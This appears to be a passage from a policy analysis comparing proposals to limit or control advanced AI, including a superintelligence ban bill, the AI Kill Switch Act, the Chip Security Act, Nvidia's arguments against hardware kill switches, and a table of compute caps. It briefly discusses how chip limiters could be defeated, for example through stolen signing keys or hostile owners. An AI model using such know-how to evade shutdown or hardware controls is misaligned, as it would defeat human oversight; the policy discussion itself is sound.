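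Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. The ban would need a definition of superintelligence that a court could apply. Casar's phrase "too powerful for humans to control" isn't one, because developers may not find out whether they can control a system until they have built it.

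### Two bills that sound like ceilings

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require the ability to throttle (slow) AI models or shut them down. Of the provisions in two much-discussed bills, throttling comes closest to a limiter. But a model would run at full speed until somebody decided to slow it, so the act is mainly an off-switch requirement. It was still a bill in early December 2026. If it does not pass before this Congress ends at the start of January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

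The Chip Security Act concerns the location of exported chips rather than their ability. It is more likely to pass because it is due to be attached to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year.

The act could still help a future effort to limit AI hardware, because chips whose location can be verified are easier to count. Officials and manufacturers would also gain experience with security functions that owners can't easily switch off.

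### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia opposes controls that would let an outsider disable its chips. In August 2025, a few days after Chinese regulators questioned the company about suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in kill switch is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states would find and exploit. His example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the authorities a way to read private messages. The government abandoned it after researchers found flaws in it.

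Aguirre had pointed to phones, which their makers can lock remotely after a theft, as evidence that such controls are practical and reasonably secure. Reber rejected the comparison because a phone's owner chooses to use that feature. He is right that the cases differ, because a limiter has to work even when the owner doesn't want it, so the owner becomes one of the attackers. That makes the device harder to secure, but it doesn't mean every such device would let strangers in.

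The objection is strongest against licences and updatable rules, because anyone who stole the signing keys could stop or unlock many chips. It doesn't apply to a chip that lacks the extra circuits, since a hacker can't switch off circuits that don't exist. Nvidia made chips of roughly that kind for China, and it put a limiter on its graphics cards for commercial reasons.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose letting the American government control its chips, because foreign customers may avoid buying them. It is less opposed to tracking. By December 2025 it had developed software that can indicate which country a chip is in. The software can help an honest owner find a missing chip, but it won't stop smugglers, because customers choose whether to install it.

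### The terms compared

| Proposal | What it caps | Value | Who enforces it | Role of hardware | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Computation behind any output, and running speed | 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, both adjustable | Governments, under an international agreement | Licences, speed limits and communication lists in chips | No date; after scientific progress and worldwide discussion |
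| MIRI's draft treaty | Training, unregistered clusters and some research | 10²⁴ FLOP; 16 H100s | A coalition led by the United States and China | Tracking of chips and checks on their use | When superintelligence no longer risks catastrophe |
| Larsen and Dean | Share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research | 15% | Companies and auditors, perhaps later the law | None | When a more durable regime replaces it, ideally after about a year |
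| Altman and Brockman | Ability relative to people | None given | Nobody named | None | Rises with confidence in safety and with human capabilities |
| Pachocki | Perplexity, with other measurements | None given | Developers, by joint commitment | None | First limit lifts when monitoring reaches an agreed milestone |
| Amodei | Ability without matching safeguards, and early use of new models in AI research | No thresholds given; a wait of 60 to 90 days | A government agency | Export controls only | Each threshold lifts when safeguards catch up |
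| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing; it requires a way to slow or stop models | None | Federal government, if the bill passes | Concerns models, not chips | No ceiling to lift |
| Chip Security Act | Nothing; it requires checks for diverted chips | None | Federal government, if the bill passes | Security mechanisms for exported chips | No ceiling to lift |
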